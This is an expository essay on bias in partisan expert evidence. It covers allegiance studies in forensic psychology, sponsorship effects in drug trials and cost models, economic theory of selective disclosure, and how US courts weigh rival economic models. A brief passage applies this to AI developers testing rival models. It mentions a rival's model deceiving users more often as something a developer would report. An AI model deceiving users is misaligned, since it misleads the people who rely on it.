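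In *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) had two independent raters rescore 44 offenders from the Texas research whom experts for both sides had assessed, and 44 for whom only the state had reported a score. The two raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, at 0.95. In the contested cases, their agreement was only 0.29 with the state's experts and 0.14 with the defence's. They also gave significantly higher scores than the experts had, rather than landing between the two sides.

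This does not prove that both sides' experts were wrong, because the raters worked only from files, and a clinician who interviews an offender may notice something that isn't in them. The raters also agreed much better with the state's experts in the uncontested cases, at 0.63. Rufino and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers may have ordered a second score mainly for offenders who were hard to assess. If so, cases with two experts are not typical, and some of the disagreement arises because these offenders are hard to assess. The same caution applies to the gap of six points.

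Short describes a study of 261 Canadian sentencing decisions for sexual assault. The researchers scored the Static-99R themselves and compared their scores with those of the experts in court. Prosecution experts tended to give higher scores than the researchers and defence experts lower ones, but there were too few defence experts for a firm conclusion.

### Attempts to find the effect again

Later experiments have found allegiance in some settings and not in others. In one from 2016, McAuliff and Arter randomly assigned 25 experts to the prosecution or the defence and gave them a transcript of a police interview with a child. Experts on the prosecution's side made a higher proportion of comments that helped the prosecution, with an effect size of 0.84. In their summary, Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, the researchers write that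 allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is *not* blatantly flawed, despite the page's title. If the interviewer has obviously led the child, experts on both sides can see it. Similarly, in studies where many teams analysed the same data, the teams agreed more when the evidence was clear.

Short tested the effect on 82 people who read a police interrogation. Some also read material from one side, and they tended to agree with that side about the suspect's guilt and how coercive the questioning was.

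Sauerland and colleagues found that experts judging a witness's credibility showed allegiance to the side that hired them, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not, although both studies used the same case materials and letters from the lawyers. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) describe both studies in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* and report a new one with preregistered hypotheses. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse and told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them.

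Participants rated the likelihood that the allegation was true from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 27 among those working for the victim's lawyer, about 28 among those working for the court, and about 20 among those working for the defence. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). Participants also listed the evidence they found most convincing, and the defence's group chose significantly more evidence against the allegation than the victim's group did (*p* = 0.047).

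The hiring party accounted for 3.9 percent of the variation in the choice of evidence and 3.6 percent of the variation in the rating. Only the first effect was statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but the two are too similar to conclude that allegiance affected the choice of evidence and not the rating. Otzipka and Volbert had planned for 206 participants, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but couldn't find enough people with the right knowledge. The result is best read as a small, uncertain effect. The participants were also less like working experts than Murrie's. Over half were still students, and they received vouchers worth 5 or 7 euros. German experts must also rule out other explanations before they call an accusation credible, which may have kept all the ratings low.

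The largest laboratory gap comes from a design that mixes drift with selection. Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) classed clinicians and advanced students as favouring the prosecution or the defence, based on their existing attitudes, then asked them to judge whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. Experts on the two sides differed by 1.87 standard deviations, more than twice the largest gap in Murrie's experiment. This is closer to what one would expect if lawyers hired only people who already agreed with them, so it doesn't mean that the effect of working for a side has grown since 2013. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.67.

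Together, the experiments make it likely that working for one side can by itself shift an expert's judgement when the evidence is open to interpretation. They don't justify applying the 0.85 figure to other professions, or even to every task in forensic psychology. That figure was the largest effect on one subjective instrument, and the same experts showed a much smaller effect on a more structured one.

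### Drug trials

A manufacturer whose trial favors its own drug can argue that companies spend money on drugs they have reason to think are better, so their trials should succeed more often. Whether this argument holds depends on what a study compares.

The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies more often reported favourable results and conclusions, and the usual checks on a trial's quality did not explain the difference. But companies and public funders don't necessarily test the same products. A company may drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of the rest. The measured funding effect can therefore include real differences between products, and this problem is greatest in broad comparisons like this one.

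The results of trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are harder to explain in this way. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials of antipsychotic drugs and found that the winner tended to be the drug of whichever company had paid for the trial.

Each company may have sincerely believed that its drug was best, but they can't all have been right. If olanzapine is better than risperidone, and risperidone is better than quetiapine, then quetiapine can't be better than olanzapine on the same measure and in the same patients. The results could all be true if the trials used different doses or different kinds of patient, but then each sponsor influenced which drug won through the design of its trial. Heres and colleagues pointed to doses, the rules for admitting patients, statistical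 methods and the wording of reports as ways a sponsor could have influenced the outcome.

The economist Tamar Oostrom used the same idea more systematically in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). She looked at sets of psychiatric drugs that different parties had compared in separate trials, and found that a drug did better when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs are the same in each comparison, the difference can't be due to companies investing in better drugs. But a company might still run a trial only where it expects its drug to do well, for instance in patients who respond to it, so her comparison measures the combined effect of sponsorship, including the choice of design and the decision whether to publish. It does not isolate the evaluator's judgement as Murrie's experiment does.

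Nobody randomly assigned sponsors to trials in these medical studies, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did randomise who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors.

### Models of cost-effectiveness

A trial at least observes patients. An economic model of a treatment also has to predict what will happen to them after the trial ends, which gives a sponsor more design choices to influence. Health economists often summarise the answer as a ratio:

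extra cost of the treatment ÷ extra quality-adjusted life-years it provides.

A quality-adjusted life-year is one year in full health, or an equivalent longer period in worse health. Suppose a new drug costs 20,000 euros more than the old one. If the modeller assumes that the drug's benefit ends with the trial, she may estimate a gain of half a quality-adjusted life-year, at a cost of 40,000 euros per year gained. If she assumes that the benefit lasts long enough to add a full year, the cost falls to 20,000 euros. As with the two estimates of the cartel's overcharge, both models can use the same trial data and contain no errors.

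*Industry Sponsorship Bias in Cost Effectiveness Analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared published analyses in a large registry and found that industry-funded analyses reported more favourable ratios than the others. As with the Cochrane review, manufacturers can reply that a company expecting a poor ratio may never commission an analysis, or may not publish it, and that the products in the two groups differ. The comparison is good evidence that readers of sponsored analyses will see favourable results more often, but weaker evidence of how far a sponsor can change the result for a given drug.

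An older study comes closer to that question because it compares different models of the same treatments, so the quality of the treatment can't explain a difference in results. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to pay for, has received economic models from both manufacturers and independent university groups. *Comparing Estimates of Cost Effectiveness Submitted to the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) by Different Organisations* (Miners and colleagues, 2005) found that the manufacturers' estimates were generally more favourable. But the university groups' figures were also estimates, and an assessor who distrusts manufacturers may choose assumptions that are too cautious. The gap therefore measures how much the manufacturer's estimate differed from another analyst's, which may be more or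 less than its actual error.

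## When opposition between the parties brings out the truth

A regulator who receives only a manufacturer's model has to guess how much it favours the manufacturer. If a competitor also submits evidence, he may not have to guess, because each side has a reason to show him what the other left out. Lawyers often use this argument to defend trials. Economists have worked out when it holds, and it can fail even when the parties are strongly opposed.

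### Why a party would disclose bad news

Suppose the sellers in the cartel example have an internal document that proves the true overcharge, which may be 0, 10, 20 or 30 euros per unit. The judge thinks the four figures are equally likely. The sellers can show him the document or withhold it, but they can't forge it, and he knows they have it.

If the judge inferred nothing from a seller's silence, he would estimate the average, 15. Sellers whose documented figure is 0 or 10 would therefore show the document. The judge can work this out, so when he sees no document he concludes that the figure is 20 or 30 and raises his estimate to 25. Sellers with a figure of 20 would then show theirs too. Only sellers with a figure of 30 have no reason to, so the judge can infer their figure from their silence, and they gain nothing by withholding it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave an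 early version of this argument.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked what competition between parties adds. It may add nothing when the judge is as shrewd as this one, because he can get the truth from the sellers alone. But a trusting judge believes any document he sees and keeps his estimate at 15 if he sees none, so sellers with a figure of 20 or 30 can safely say nothing.

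If the buyer has a copy of the document, even the trusting judge will reach the right answer. When the true figure is above 15, the buyer shows him the document, and when it is below 15, the sellers do. Whenever he is about to make a mistake, one of the parties prefers the truth and can prove it, so he doesn't have to think about anyone's motives.

Both versions of the argument need several assumptions, but not the same ones.

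| Assumption | One party, shrewd judge | Two opposed parties, trusting judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parties can withhold evidence but can't falsify it | Needed | Needed |
| Showing evidence costs little or nothing | Needed | Needed |
| The judge understands evidence once he sees it | Needed | Needed |
| A party that would gain from the truth knows it and can prove it | Not needed for the worst possible fact | Needed whenever the judge would otherwise be wrong |
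| The judge knows what the party could have shown | Needed | Not needed |
| The judge knows which decision the party wants | Needed | Not needed |
| The judge treats silence as bad news | Needed | Not needed |
| Whenever the judge would be wrong, some party prefers the right decision | Not needed | Needed |

Milgrom and Roberts argue that competition alone can be enough for a trusting judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competing parties and a good deal of scepticism.

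### A coin and two selective witnesses

In the cartel example, a single document settles the question, but statistical evidence is rarely conclusive, and a party can get more of it by paying for more studies. *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) examines a jury that sees only evidence the parties have selected but treats it as a random sample.

Suppose two parties dispute how often a coin lands heads, and the true rate is 60 percent. The first wants the judge to believe the rate is high, and the second wants him to believe it is low. Each tosses the coin 100 times and shows only the tosses that help its case. On average, the first shows 60 heads and the second shows 40 tails. The judge thinks these are 100 unselected tosses and correctly infers a rate of 60 percent.

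Together, the parties hid half of the 200 tosses, but their omissions cancelled out. The judge's estimate is also almost as precise as an honest count of all 200, typically missing by about 0.035.

If one side can afford more tosses, the omissions no longer cancel:

inferred odds of heads = true odds × (tosses by the heads side ÷ tosses by the tails side).

The true odds of heads are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the heads side makes 300 tosses and the tails side 100, the judge sees 180 heads and 40 tails. He infers odds of 4.5, which means the coin lands heads 82 percent of the time. If the tails side makes 300 tosses and the heads side 100, he sees 60 heads and 120 tails and concludes that tails is more likely, although every toss he saw was genuine.

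This example fixes the number of tosses in advance, but in Froeb and Kobayashi's model, evidence costs money and each litigant decides whether to produce any. The jury is also biased by its prior beliefs. Froeb and Kobayashi found that the jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

For example, suppose the judge divides 10,000 euros between the sides in proportion to the probability he infers, and each toss costs 24 euros. A head then costs the heads side 40 euros on average (24 ÷ 0.6), and a tail costs the tails side 60 euros (24 ÷ 0.4). When the judge has seen *H* heads and *T* tails, one more head is worth about 10,000 × *T*/(*H* + *T*)² to the heads side, and one more tail is worth about 10,000 × *H*/(*H* + *T*)² to the tails side. At 60 heads and 40 tails, these values are 40 and 60 euros, the same as the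 costs. Both sides therefore stop after 100 tosses each, so they spend equally even though no one told them to.

If the judge is biased and starts as if he had already seen 20 heads, the heads side will add only 40 of its own. The total will again be 60 heads and 40 tails, so the bias will have no effect. But if he starts as if he had seen 100 heads, the heads side has no reason to toss. The tails side shows about 29 tails before more become too expensive, and the judge estimates the chance of heads at 0.77.

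Equal spending also depends on equal stakes. If the heads side has three times as much to gain from each change in the judge's estimate, it will toss three times as often, and the judge will again infer 0.82. This could realistically happen when a company whose survival depends on a finding faces a customer who has lost a few hundred euros.

Drawing on Froeb and Kobayashi, Posner (1999), then chief judge of an American appeals court, argues more optimistically in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that competition tends to help the party that deserves to win. His reason is that the side with the stronger case can generally find favourable evidence more cheaply. The heads side has this advantage in the coin example, but only by a factor of 1.5, and a rival with three times as many tosses more than cancels it.

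### Advocates against a neutral investigator

A court could appoint one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides, instead of hearing two parties who each present evidence selectively. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why the investigator might find less than the parties would. The court can't observe how hard he searches, so it may have to base his pay on the decision that follows.

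Suppose a court can raise a payment, cut it or leave it unchanged. An investigator can search for evidence for a raise, for a cut or for both. Each search takes effort he values at 10 euros and succeeds half the time. The court changes the payment only if it sees evidence for one direction and none for the other. If it pays the investigator for a change, he will stop as soon as he finds something, because evidence for the other side would cost him his fee. If it pays him more for leaving the payment unchanged, he can earn that fee without searching. No fee that depends only on the decision will make him search thoroughly in both directions.

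The court could instead hire two advocates and pay each a little over 40 euros if the decision goes his way. When both search, each has a one-in-four chance of finding evidence while his opponent finds none. Searching is therefore worth slightly more than 10 euros to each advocate, so both will search.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper on the same problem, allows the court to pay for evidence instead of decisions and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents. Advocates search harder than a neutral investigator because each loses if he finds nothing, so neither paper's result requires them to be more honest.

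Posner makes a similar case for trial lawyers. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a judge has found the facts correctly, so a judge who investigates for himself gets little credit for doing it well, while lawyers have strong reasons to look for evidence and for flaws in the other side's evidence. He concedes that lawyers duplicate each other's work and may spend more on it than society gains.

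Even if advocates gather more evidence, a judge still has to combine what they choose to show. In the earlier case, the buyer and the sellers each ran ten independent analyses of a true overcharge of 10 euros, and the figures they chose to report averaged 16.2 and 3.8. A judge who took the midpoint would be right on average, but would typically miss by about 1.7 euros, compared with 0.9 for a neutral investigator who averaged all twenty analyses. If the buyer could afford twenty analyses and the sellers only one, the midpoint would rise to about 13.7. The midpoint would also be wrong if all the analyses shared a mistaken assumption.

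*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a judge who relies on each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages the evidence, and concludes that neither is always better. Extreme results are poor guides to the truth when errors follow a bell curve, as they do here, but can be good ones when errors spread evenly over a fixed range. The parties also tend to know more about the facts than a neutral investigator does.

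Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, reaches the stronger conclusion that hearing the parties is strictly better than having an arbitrator investigate alone, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

For example, an arbitrator must decide whether the sellers fixed prices, and he thinks both answers equally likely. The sellers can prove the truth in 80 percent of cases and the buyer in 20 percent. An arbitrator who investigates alone learns the truth in half of all cases and guesses in the rest, so he is right 75 percent of the time. If he instead hears the parties and rules against the sellers unless they prove their innocence, he is right 90 percent of the time, because he is always right when they fixed prices and right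 80 percent of the time when they did not.

If he put the burden on the buyer instead, he would be right only 60 percent of the time, which is worse than if he investigated alone. So he has to know which side ought to have the evidence. Posner similarly argues that silence justifies an inference against a party that could easily have produced favourable evidence.

### When parties choose which test to run

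So far the parties have looked for facts that already exist. A party that designs its own test can also choose an honest one from which a regulator learns less than he could have.

Suppose a regulator approves any product that is at least 80 percent likely to be safe. A company has 100 products, of which 40 are safe, but nobody knows which ones. A perfect test would get only those 40 approved. The company instead chooses a coarse test that passes all 40 safe products and 10 of the 60 unsafe ones. Of the 50 that pass, 80 percent are safe, so the regulator approves them all. The company has published the test's design and every result, so the regulator knows that some of the 50 are unsafe but can't tell which.

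A rival that gains from every rejection can order another test of those 50 products. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that, under certain conditions, this kind of competition leads to full disclosure when the parties' interests are completely opposed. Any doubt that helps one party hurts the other, which will commission a test to remove it.

In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), the parties still choose their tests in public, but they see their results privately and can withhold some of them, as long as they don't falsify any. More competition again tends to bring out more information, but only if each party can choose any test it likes, including one that builds on its rival's. A competitor that can buy a product but can't see its design records doesn't have that freedom.

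People in a laboratory behaved roughly as this theory predicts. In the experiment *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second sender increased the total information and gave the decision-maker a better payoff. The original sender also relied less on a noisy way of communicating. But the two senders together still did not reveal everything.

Companies that compete for customers often control only the evidence about their own products, so a rival can't fill the gaps they leave. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each company in this situation discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but that disclosure becomes complete only as that number approaches infinity. In its model, disclosure would therefore be incomplete in an industry with three or four large companies.

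### Secret tests, unequal budgets and claims nobody can check

The disclosure argument weakens when the judge doesn't know whether a party has evidence. Suppose the sellers in the cartel example have their document in only half of all cases, and the judge can't tell which. Silence may now mean they have no document. Sellers with a figure of 0 or 10 will still disclose it, but those with 20 or 30 will keep quiet, and the judge's best estimate after silence is about 18.3. Sellers hiding a figure of 30 save nearly 12 euros a unit, even though the judge reasons perfectly.

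*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses judges who are unsure what a party knows. If they were sure, it wouldn't matter whether they consulted a party whose interests were close to their own or far from them. When they are unsure, they can do better with the party whose interests are closer. So who runs a test matters most when outsiders can't find out which tests took place. A developer that tests its AI model privately and publishes only the results it chooses is in the sellers' position, and a competitor can't ask for a result it doesn't know exists.

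Unequal budgets are, in principle, easier to correct for. A judge who knew that one side had tossed the coin three times as often could divide the odds of 4.5 by 3 and get the right answer. But he would need a record of all the tosses, and parties that report selectively have no reason to volunteer one.

Adding parties does not necessarily make up for these problems. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is costly, each party discloses less if it expects others to disclose more. Adding a party can then leave a judge worse off.

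A more basic failure occurs when nobody can check a claim. If the heads side can write down 180 heads without tossing the coin, and lying has no downside for it, the judge can learn nothing from its claims or its silence. Where falsifying evidence does have a downside, Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, each party is more honest when the other reveals more.

Model-based evidence can only be partly checked, as the two cartel estimates showed. The opposing parties may bring every useful invoice into court and still leave the judge with claims of 30 million and 10 million euros. AI evaluations can have the same problem. If only the developer can run an unreleased model, or if the developer keeps the harness secret, a rival may doubt the score but can't show that it is wrong.

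### A fact that both parties prefer to hide

The trusting judge in Milgrom and Roberts's argument can rely on the parties only if at least one of them wants the truth to come out. Parties who oppose each other on one question can share an interest on another. Suppose the cartel's product was also contaminated, and both the sellers and the buyer, who resold it to the public, know this. If either side mentions it, both may face claims from injured customers. Their dispute over the overcharge may lead the judge to exactly the right figure, but neither side will tell him about the contamination.

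Parties sometimes agree openly to leave evidence out. Posner describes a case in which one side could slightly improve its chances by presenting a piece of evidence, and the other could cancel the gain by presenting its own at the same cost. Both save money if they agree to present neither piece, and American courts normally enforce such agreements. The outcome stays the same, so the omission harms neither party. But Posner also notes that accurate judgments benefit people outside the case, so litigants may spend too little on finding the truth.

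Competitors in one industry can reach the same silence without any agreement. Suppose two companies each earn 100 million euros a year, and company B discovers a hazard in company A's product that its own product shares. If B publishes the finding and the public blames only A, then A loses 30 million, of which 15 million goes to B. If someone then finds the hazard in B's product too, each company loses 30 million. Write *q* for the probability that this happens. In millions of euros, B can expect to gain

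15 × (1 − *q*) − 30 × *q* = 15 − 45*q*.

B therefore gains from publishing only if *q* is below one third. If publication would also lead to new rules that cost each company 15 million, B would gain nothing even if *q* were zero. Company A faces the same calculation about B's product, so each may keep quiet for its own reasons, with no secret agreement for an investigator to find.

If only A's product has the hazard, however, *q* is zero, and B gains 15 million by exposing it. So the same two companies may criticise each other loudly and often, but only for faults they don't share. Someone who follows the quarrel could easily conclude, wrongly, that they would have exposed anything serious.

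Comparative tests can miss a common hazard even when both companies are honest. Suppose A's product causes harm *h* + *a* and B's causes *h* + *b*, where *h* is the harm that any product of this type does. A test that reports only how much worse A's product is will find

(*h* + *a*) − (*h* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The common harm *h* cancels out of the comparison. In the antipsychotic trials, for example, two manufacturers could argue for years over which drug works better. If both drugs damaged patients' health equally, comparing them would not reveal it. Someone would have to test the drugs against a placebo or another kind of treatment, and neither manufacturer would have a commercial reason to pay for that.

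The same limit applies to competing AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have tested each other's models. A developer has a reason to report that a rival's model deceives users more often than its own. It has much less reason to publicise a weakness it expects to find in every leading model, especially if the news could lead to regulation of the whole industry or frighten away customers. Developers may still disclose shared problems because their staff care about safety or want to protect the company's reputation, but rivalry alone doesn't give them a reason to.

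More competitors of the same kind won't necessarily bring out the truth, because ten companies whose products share a hazard may all lose if it becomes known. Disclosure is more likely when someone gains from it. If one of the companies has found a remedy, it can advertise the danger and sell the remedy. Insurers and makers of a different type of product have no such hazard of their own to hide, and injured customers may sue. All of them need enough access to the product to prove what they suspect.

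A sceptical regulator could also treat the entire industry's silence about a hazard as bad news, but only if he knew that the companies could test for it and what an honest result would look like. He won't notice their silence if nobody outside the industry has thought of the hazard.

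## How courts admit and weigh rival models

In an American federal court, the judge first decides whether an expert may testify, which lawyers call admission. The jury in many damages cases, or the judge in a merger case, then decides how much weight to give the testimony. Both experts in the cartel example could be allowed to testify, even though their figures of 30 million and 10 million euros can't both be right.

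### Whether the expert may testify

The modern test for admission comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The families of two children born with malformed limbs blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and said that none had found the drug to cause such defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because other scientists did not generally accept their methods.

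The Supreme Court held that general acceptance could not be the only test. It told judges to also consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how often it gives wrong answers. These factors are a guide, not a checklist, and they suit a laboratory technique better than a damages model. An economist can point to many published studies that use before-and-after comparisons, but she can't state their error rate, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the cartel.

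Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must help whoever decides the facts, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The Supreme Court had already set that standard, but Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had been leaving juries to decide whether testimony met the requirements. If an expert had used too little data, for example, a judge might let her testify and tell the jury to take the weakness into account.

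The "more likely than not" standard applies to whether the expert's work is reliable, not to whether the conclusion is true. A judge can admit the buyer's expert without finding that the overcharge was probably 30 euros, and can also admit the sellers' expert.

The requirements for admitting expert testimony do not concern who pays the expert. American courts generally treat a fee as a reason to give testimony less weight rather than to exclude it. If payment disqualified experts, few litigants could call one, since few experts would do the work unpaid. Federal rules require retained experts to disclose their pay and list the cases in which they testified over the previous four years, so an opponent can show the jury who usually hires them.

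When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges said in 1995 that payment alone does not necessarily cast doubt on an expert's testimony. They were more concerned about why the research was done, because scientists who studied a drug before any lawsuit had less reason to reach a litigant's preferred answer. If experts had formed their opinions for the case, the party calling them had to offer other objective evidence of reliability, such as peer-reviewed publication. Otherwise, the experts had to explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an independent source that supported the method. The families' experts had not studied Bendectin independently of the litigation or published their reanalysis, and the manufacturer won.

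The 1995 decision allows research done for litigation but requires more support for it. This does little to help a court choose between two economists in a cartel case, because both usually build their models for the lawsuit.

Judges sometimes exclude economic models. Peruzzi searched for federal competition cases that discussed certain kinds of economic model and found 22 between 2000 and 2022. In seven of them, judges ruled on whether to admit an expert's testimony, and in three of those seven they excluded the expert. One was the Stanford economist Robert Hall, whose model of competition did not fit the economic realities of the market. In another of the seven, the judge admitted the expert and complained that parties challenge testimony only because it hurts their case. Seven rulings are too few to show how often such challenges succeed.

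### Whether the model fits the case

A model can use a standard method and still measure the wrong thing. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), cable television subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of raising prices in four ways. The trial judge let them proceed as a group on only one claim, that Comcast had deterred rivals from building competing networks. Their expert's model estimated damages of about $876 million by comparing actual prices with those in a market free of all four practices.

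Suppose the four practices together raised a monthly bill from 40 to 50 dollars, and deterring rivals accounted for 3 dollars of the increase. The model's estimate would still be 10 dollars. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a damages model must measure only the harm that follows from the theory of liability still in the case. *Comcast* was about when many customers may sue together, not when an expert may testify, but lawyers also cite it to attack damages models in other settings.

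*EcoFactor v. Google* (2025) concerned the facts behind a damages model. A jury had awarded EcoFactor about $20 million for Google's infringement of a smart thermostat patent. EcoFactor's damages expert had told the jury that three other companies agreed to pay EcoFactor a particular royalty for each thermostat. But their contracts provided for lump sums and recorded the royalty rate only as what EcoFactor believed to be reasonable. The full Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held by eight votes to two that the expert's claim lacked sufficient facts or data, and ordered a new trial on damages.

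*EcoFactor* makes it harder for an expert to present a client's belief as a market fact. It helps less when the facts are sound and the experts disagree about an assumption, as with the two cartel estimates. A judge who finds reasonable support for each side's assumption will admit both estimates.

### What a judge can do with two models

The judge or jury can adopt one model, take parts of each, reject both, or rely mainly on documents and witnesses. Juries rarely explain which they chose. Merger trials are more informative because a judge decides whether to block the merger and publishes the reasons.

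When the government challenged the merger of the health insurers Aetna and Humana, the judge largely accepted the analysis of the government's economist, Aviv Nevo. Nevo had run several tests that all supported the same conclusion, and had repeated much of the work with the opposing expert's estimates. The judge could therefore accept his conclusion without deciding whose estimates were better. In *CCC Holdings*, the judge rejected the government economist's prediction that the merged company would raise prices on its own, but blocked the merger because the remaining companies might coordinate their behaviour. In the case about the insurers Anthem and Cigna, the two sides reached conflicting results from company bidding data, so the judge turned to internal messages that showed the two insurers competing hard.

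*New York v. Deutsche Telekom* (2020) is the best-known example of a judge setting both sides' models aside. A group of states tried to stop a merger of the mobile phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint. The judge wrote that the experts' costly and conflicting models "essentially cancel each other out", and he allowed the merger, relying more on documents and industry witnesses. Executives testified about their plans, engineers about the network, and managers at Dish, another company, about entering the market.

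The judge accepted the states' definition of the market, relying on their economist. But he gave little weight to the same economist's calculation of the pressure on prices, because it left out the extra network capacity that the merger would create.

*The Future of Economics in Merger Trials*, by Hatzitaskos, Meyer and Nevo (2021), shows that partial reliance in its review of five merger trials that American governments lost between 2018 and 2020. The judge in the Sprint case also looked at T-Mobile's 2013 purchase of the smaller company MetroPCS. T-Mobile had achieved the promised savings sooner than it predicted and had lowered MetroPCS's prices, which made its forecasts about Sprint more believable.

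Courts that rely on executives instead of economists still face a conflict of interest, because executives who want a merger have a reason to emphasize its benefits. Hatzitaskos and colleagues report that some supporters of stricter enforcement criticize courts for relying on executives in this way. An executive's testimony is easier for a judge to follow than a pricing model, but that doesn't make it more reliable. Internal documents from before the merger plan are better evidence, because their writers had less reason to consider how a judge would read them.

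If the two sides' models cancel out and the judge in a merger trial can't decide, the government loses because it has the burden of proof. In a merger case involving the travel-booking companies Sabre and Farelogix, the judge found the government more persuasive on several points and thought that Sabre would have an incentive to raise prices. He still ruled for the companies, because the government had not persuaded him that Sabre would act on that incentive. A defendant's expert may therefore need only to create doubt, which helps explain why so many defence experts criticise the plaintiff's model without building their own.

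### How often judges rely on economists

Lawyers often say that opposing economists cancel each other out in merger trials, and a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has said the same. Rafkin and Kuykendall (2021) tested this claim in *Antitrust Cancel Culture*, an article in the American Bar Association's antitrust magazine. They read the opinions in 18 merger challenges that federal trial judges decided between May 2007 and September 2020. They left out hospital mergers, mergers between companies at different stages of production, and cases before the Federal Trade Commission's own administrative court. They set aside one of the 18 because it depended on a single factual question that needed no economic analysis.

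They rated the judge's reliance on economists in the other 17 as low, medium or high. "High" means the economic analysis mattered a great deal to the stated conclusions, including where a party lost because the judge rejected its expert. "Medium" means it supported the general direction of the decision, and "low" means it mattered little.

| Reliance on economists | Cases | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
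| High | 9 | 7 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 |
| Low | 2 | 0 |

*Deutsche Telekom* was the only case in which the judge said that the experts cancelled each other out. In the other low-rated case, the judge gave the economists little attention and did not say why. But no judge decided a case on economics alone, and Rafkin and Kuykendall conclude that documents and ordinary witnesses tended to matter more.

They also point out that the government won seven of the nine cases with high reliance but only four of the other nine, counting the case they had set aside. That difference is weak evidence because there are so few cases. If reliance had no connection with who won, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about a third of the time.

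The ratings are based on what judges wrote, which may differ from what persuaded them. A judge already persuaded by the documents can still cite an economist who agrees. One judge in the sample later said that his eyes glazed over when he read the economists' reports, yet his case has a medium rating. Rafkin and Kuykendall acknowledge that readers may dispute some of their ratings and that they represented a company in one of the cases. They are also lawyers who conduct merger trials, so they have a professional interest in the subject.

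Peruzzi's account of the models themselves is less favourable. Of the 15 cases in which judges weighed a plaintiff's model, the model strengthened the plaintiff's case in five. In seven it was consistent with the other evidence but had limited relevance, and in three the judge found that it did not apply or used faulty inputs. Rafkin and Kuykendall rate three of those seven cases, including Aetna's, as high reliance.

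The two surveys can both be right, because economists do more in court than present elaborate models. In *Peabody*, a case about a joint venture between coal companies, the judge declined to choose between the experts' models of competition and relied on a simpler measure of market concentration. Economists calculate it by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the total is 3,000. If the companies with 30 and 20 percent merge, it rises to 4,200. A judge can check this arithmetic, although the experts may still disagree about which companies belong in the market.

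Hatzitaskos and colleagues reviewed only cases the government lost, five in all, including the dispute over AT&T and Time Warner. In four of them, the judge criticised or rejected the government's economic evidence. They argue that the economists often failed to deal with awkward facts, not that judges had stopped listening to economics. In a case about two makers of hydrogen peroxide, for example, the government's price models relied on a market definition that the judge had already rejected. In a case about Philadelphia hospitals, the judge wanted evidence that insurers' choices followed patients' preferences and did not accept the economist's assurance that this was basic economics.

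Five defeats can't show which presentations work, since the same weaknesses may have occurred in cases the government won. Hatzitaskos and colleagues mention another explanation, that earlier victories had encouraged the government to bring harder cases. They also have a stake in the conclusion that economic testimony still matters. Hatzitaskos works at Cornerstone Research, which sells expert testimony, Meyer is a lawyer, and Nevo is a professor who testified for the government in the Sabre case with Hatzitaskos's support. Hatzitaskos and Meyer both worked for the merging side in *Deutsche Telekom*. They disclose these roles in their notes.

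### What cross-examination finds and misses

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination to expose weak testimony that passes the test for admission. The opposing lawyer can question an expert under oath before the trial and again in court, usually with help from her own expert.

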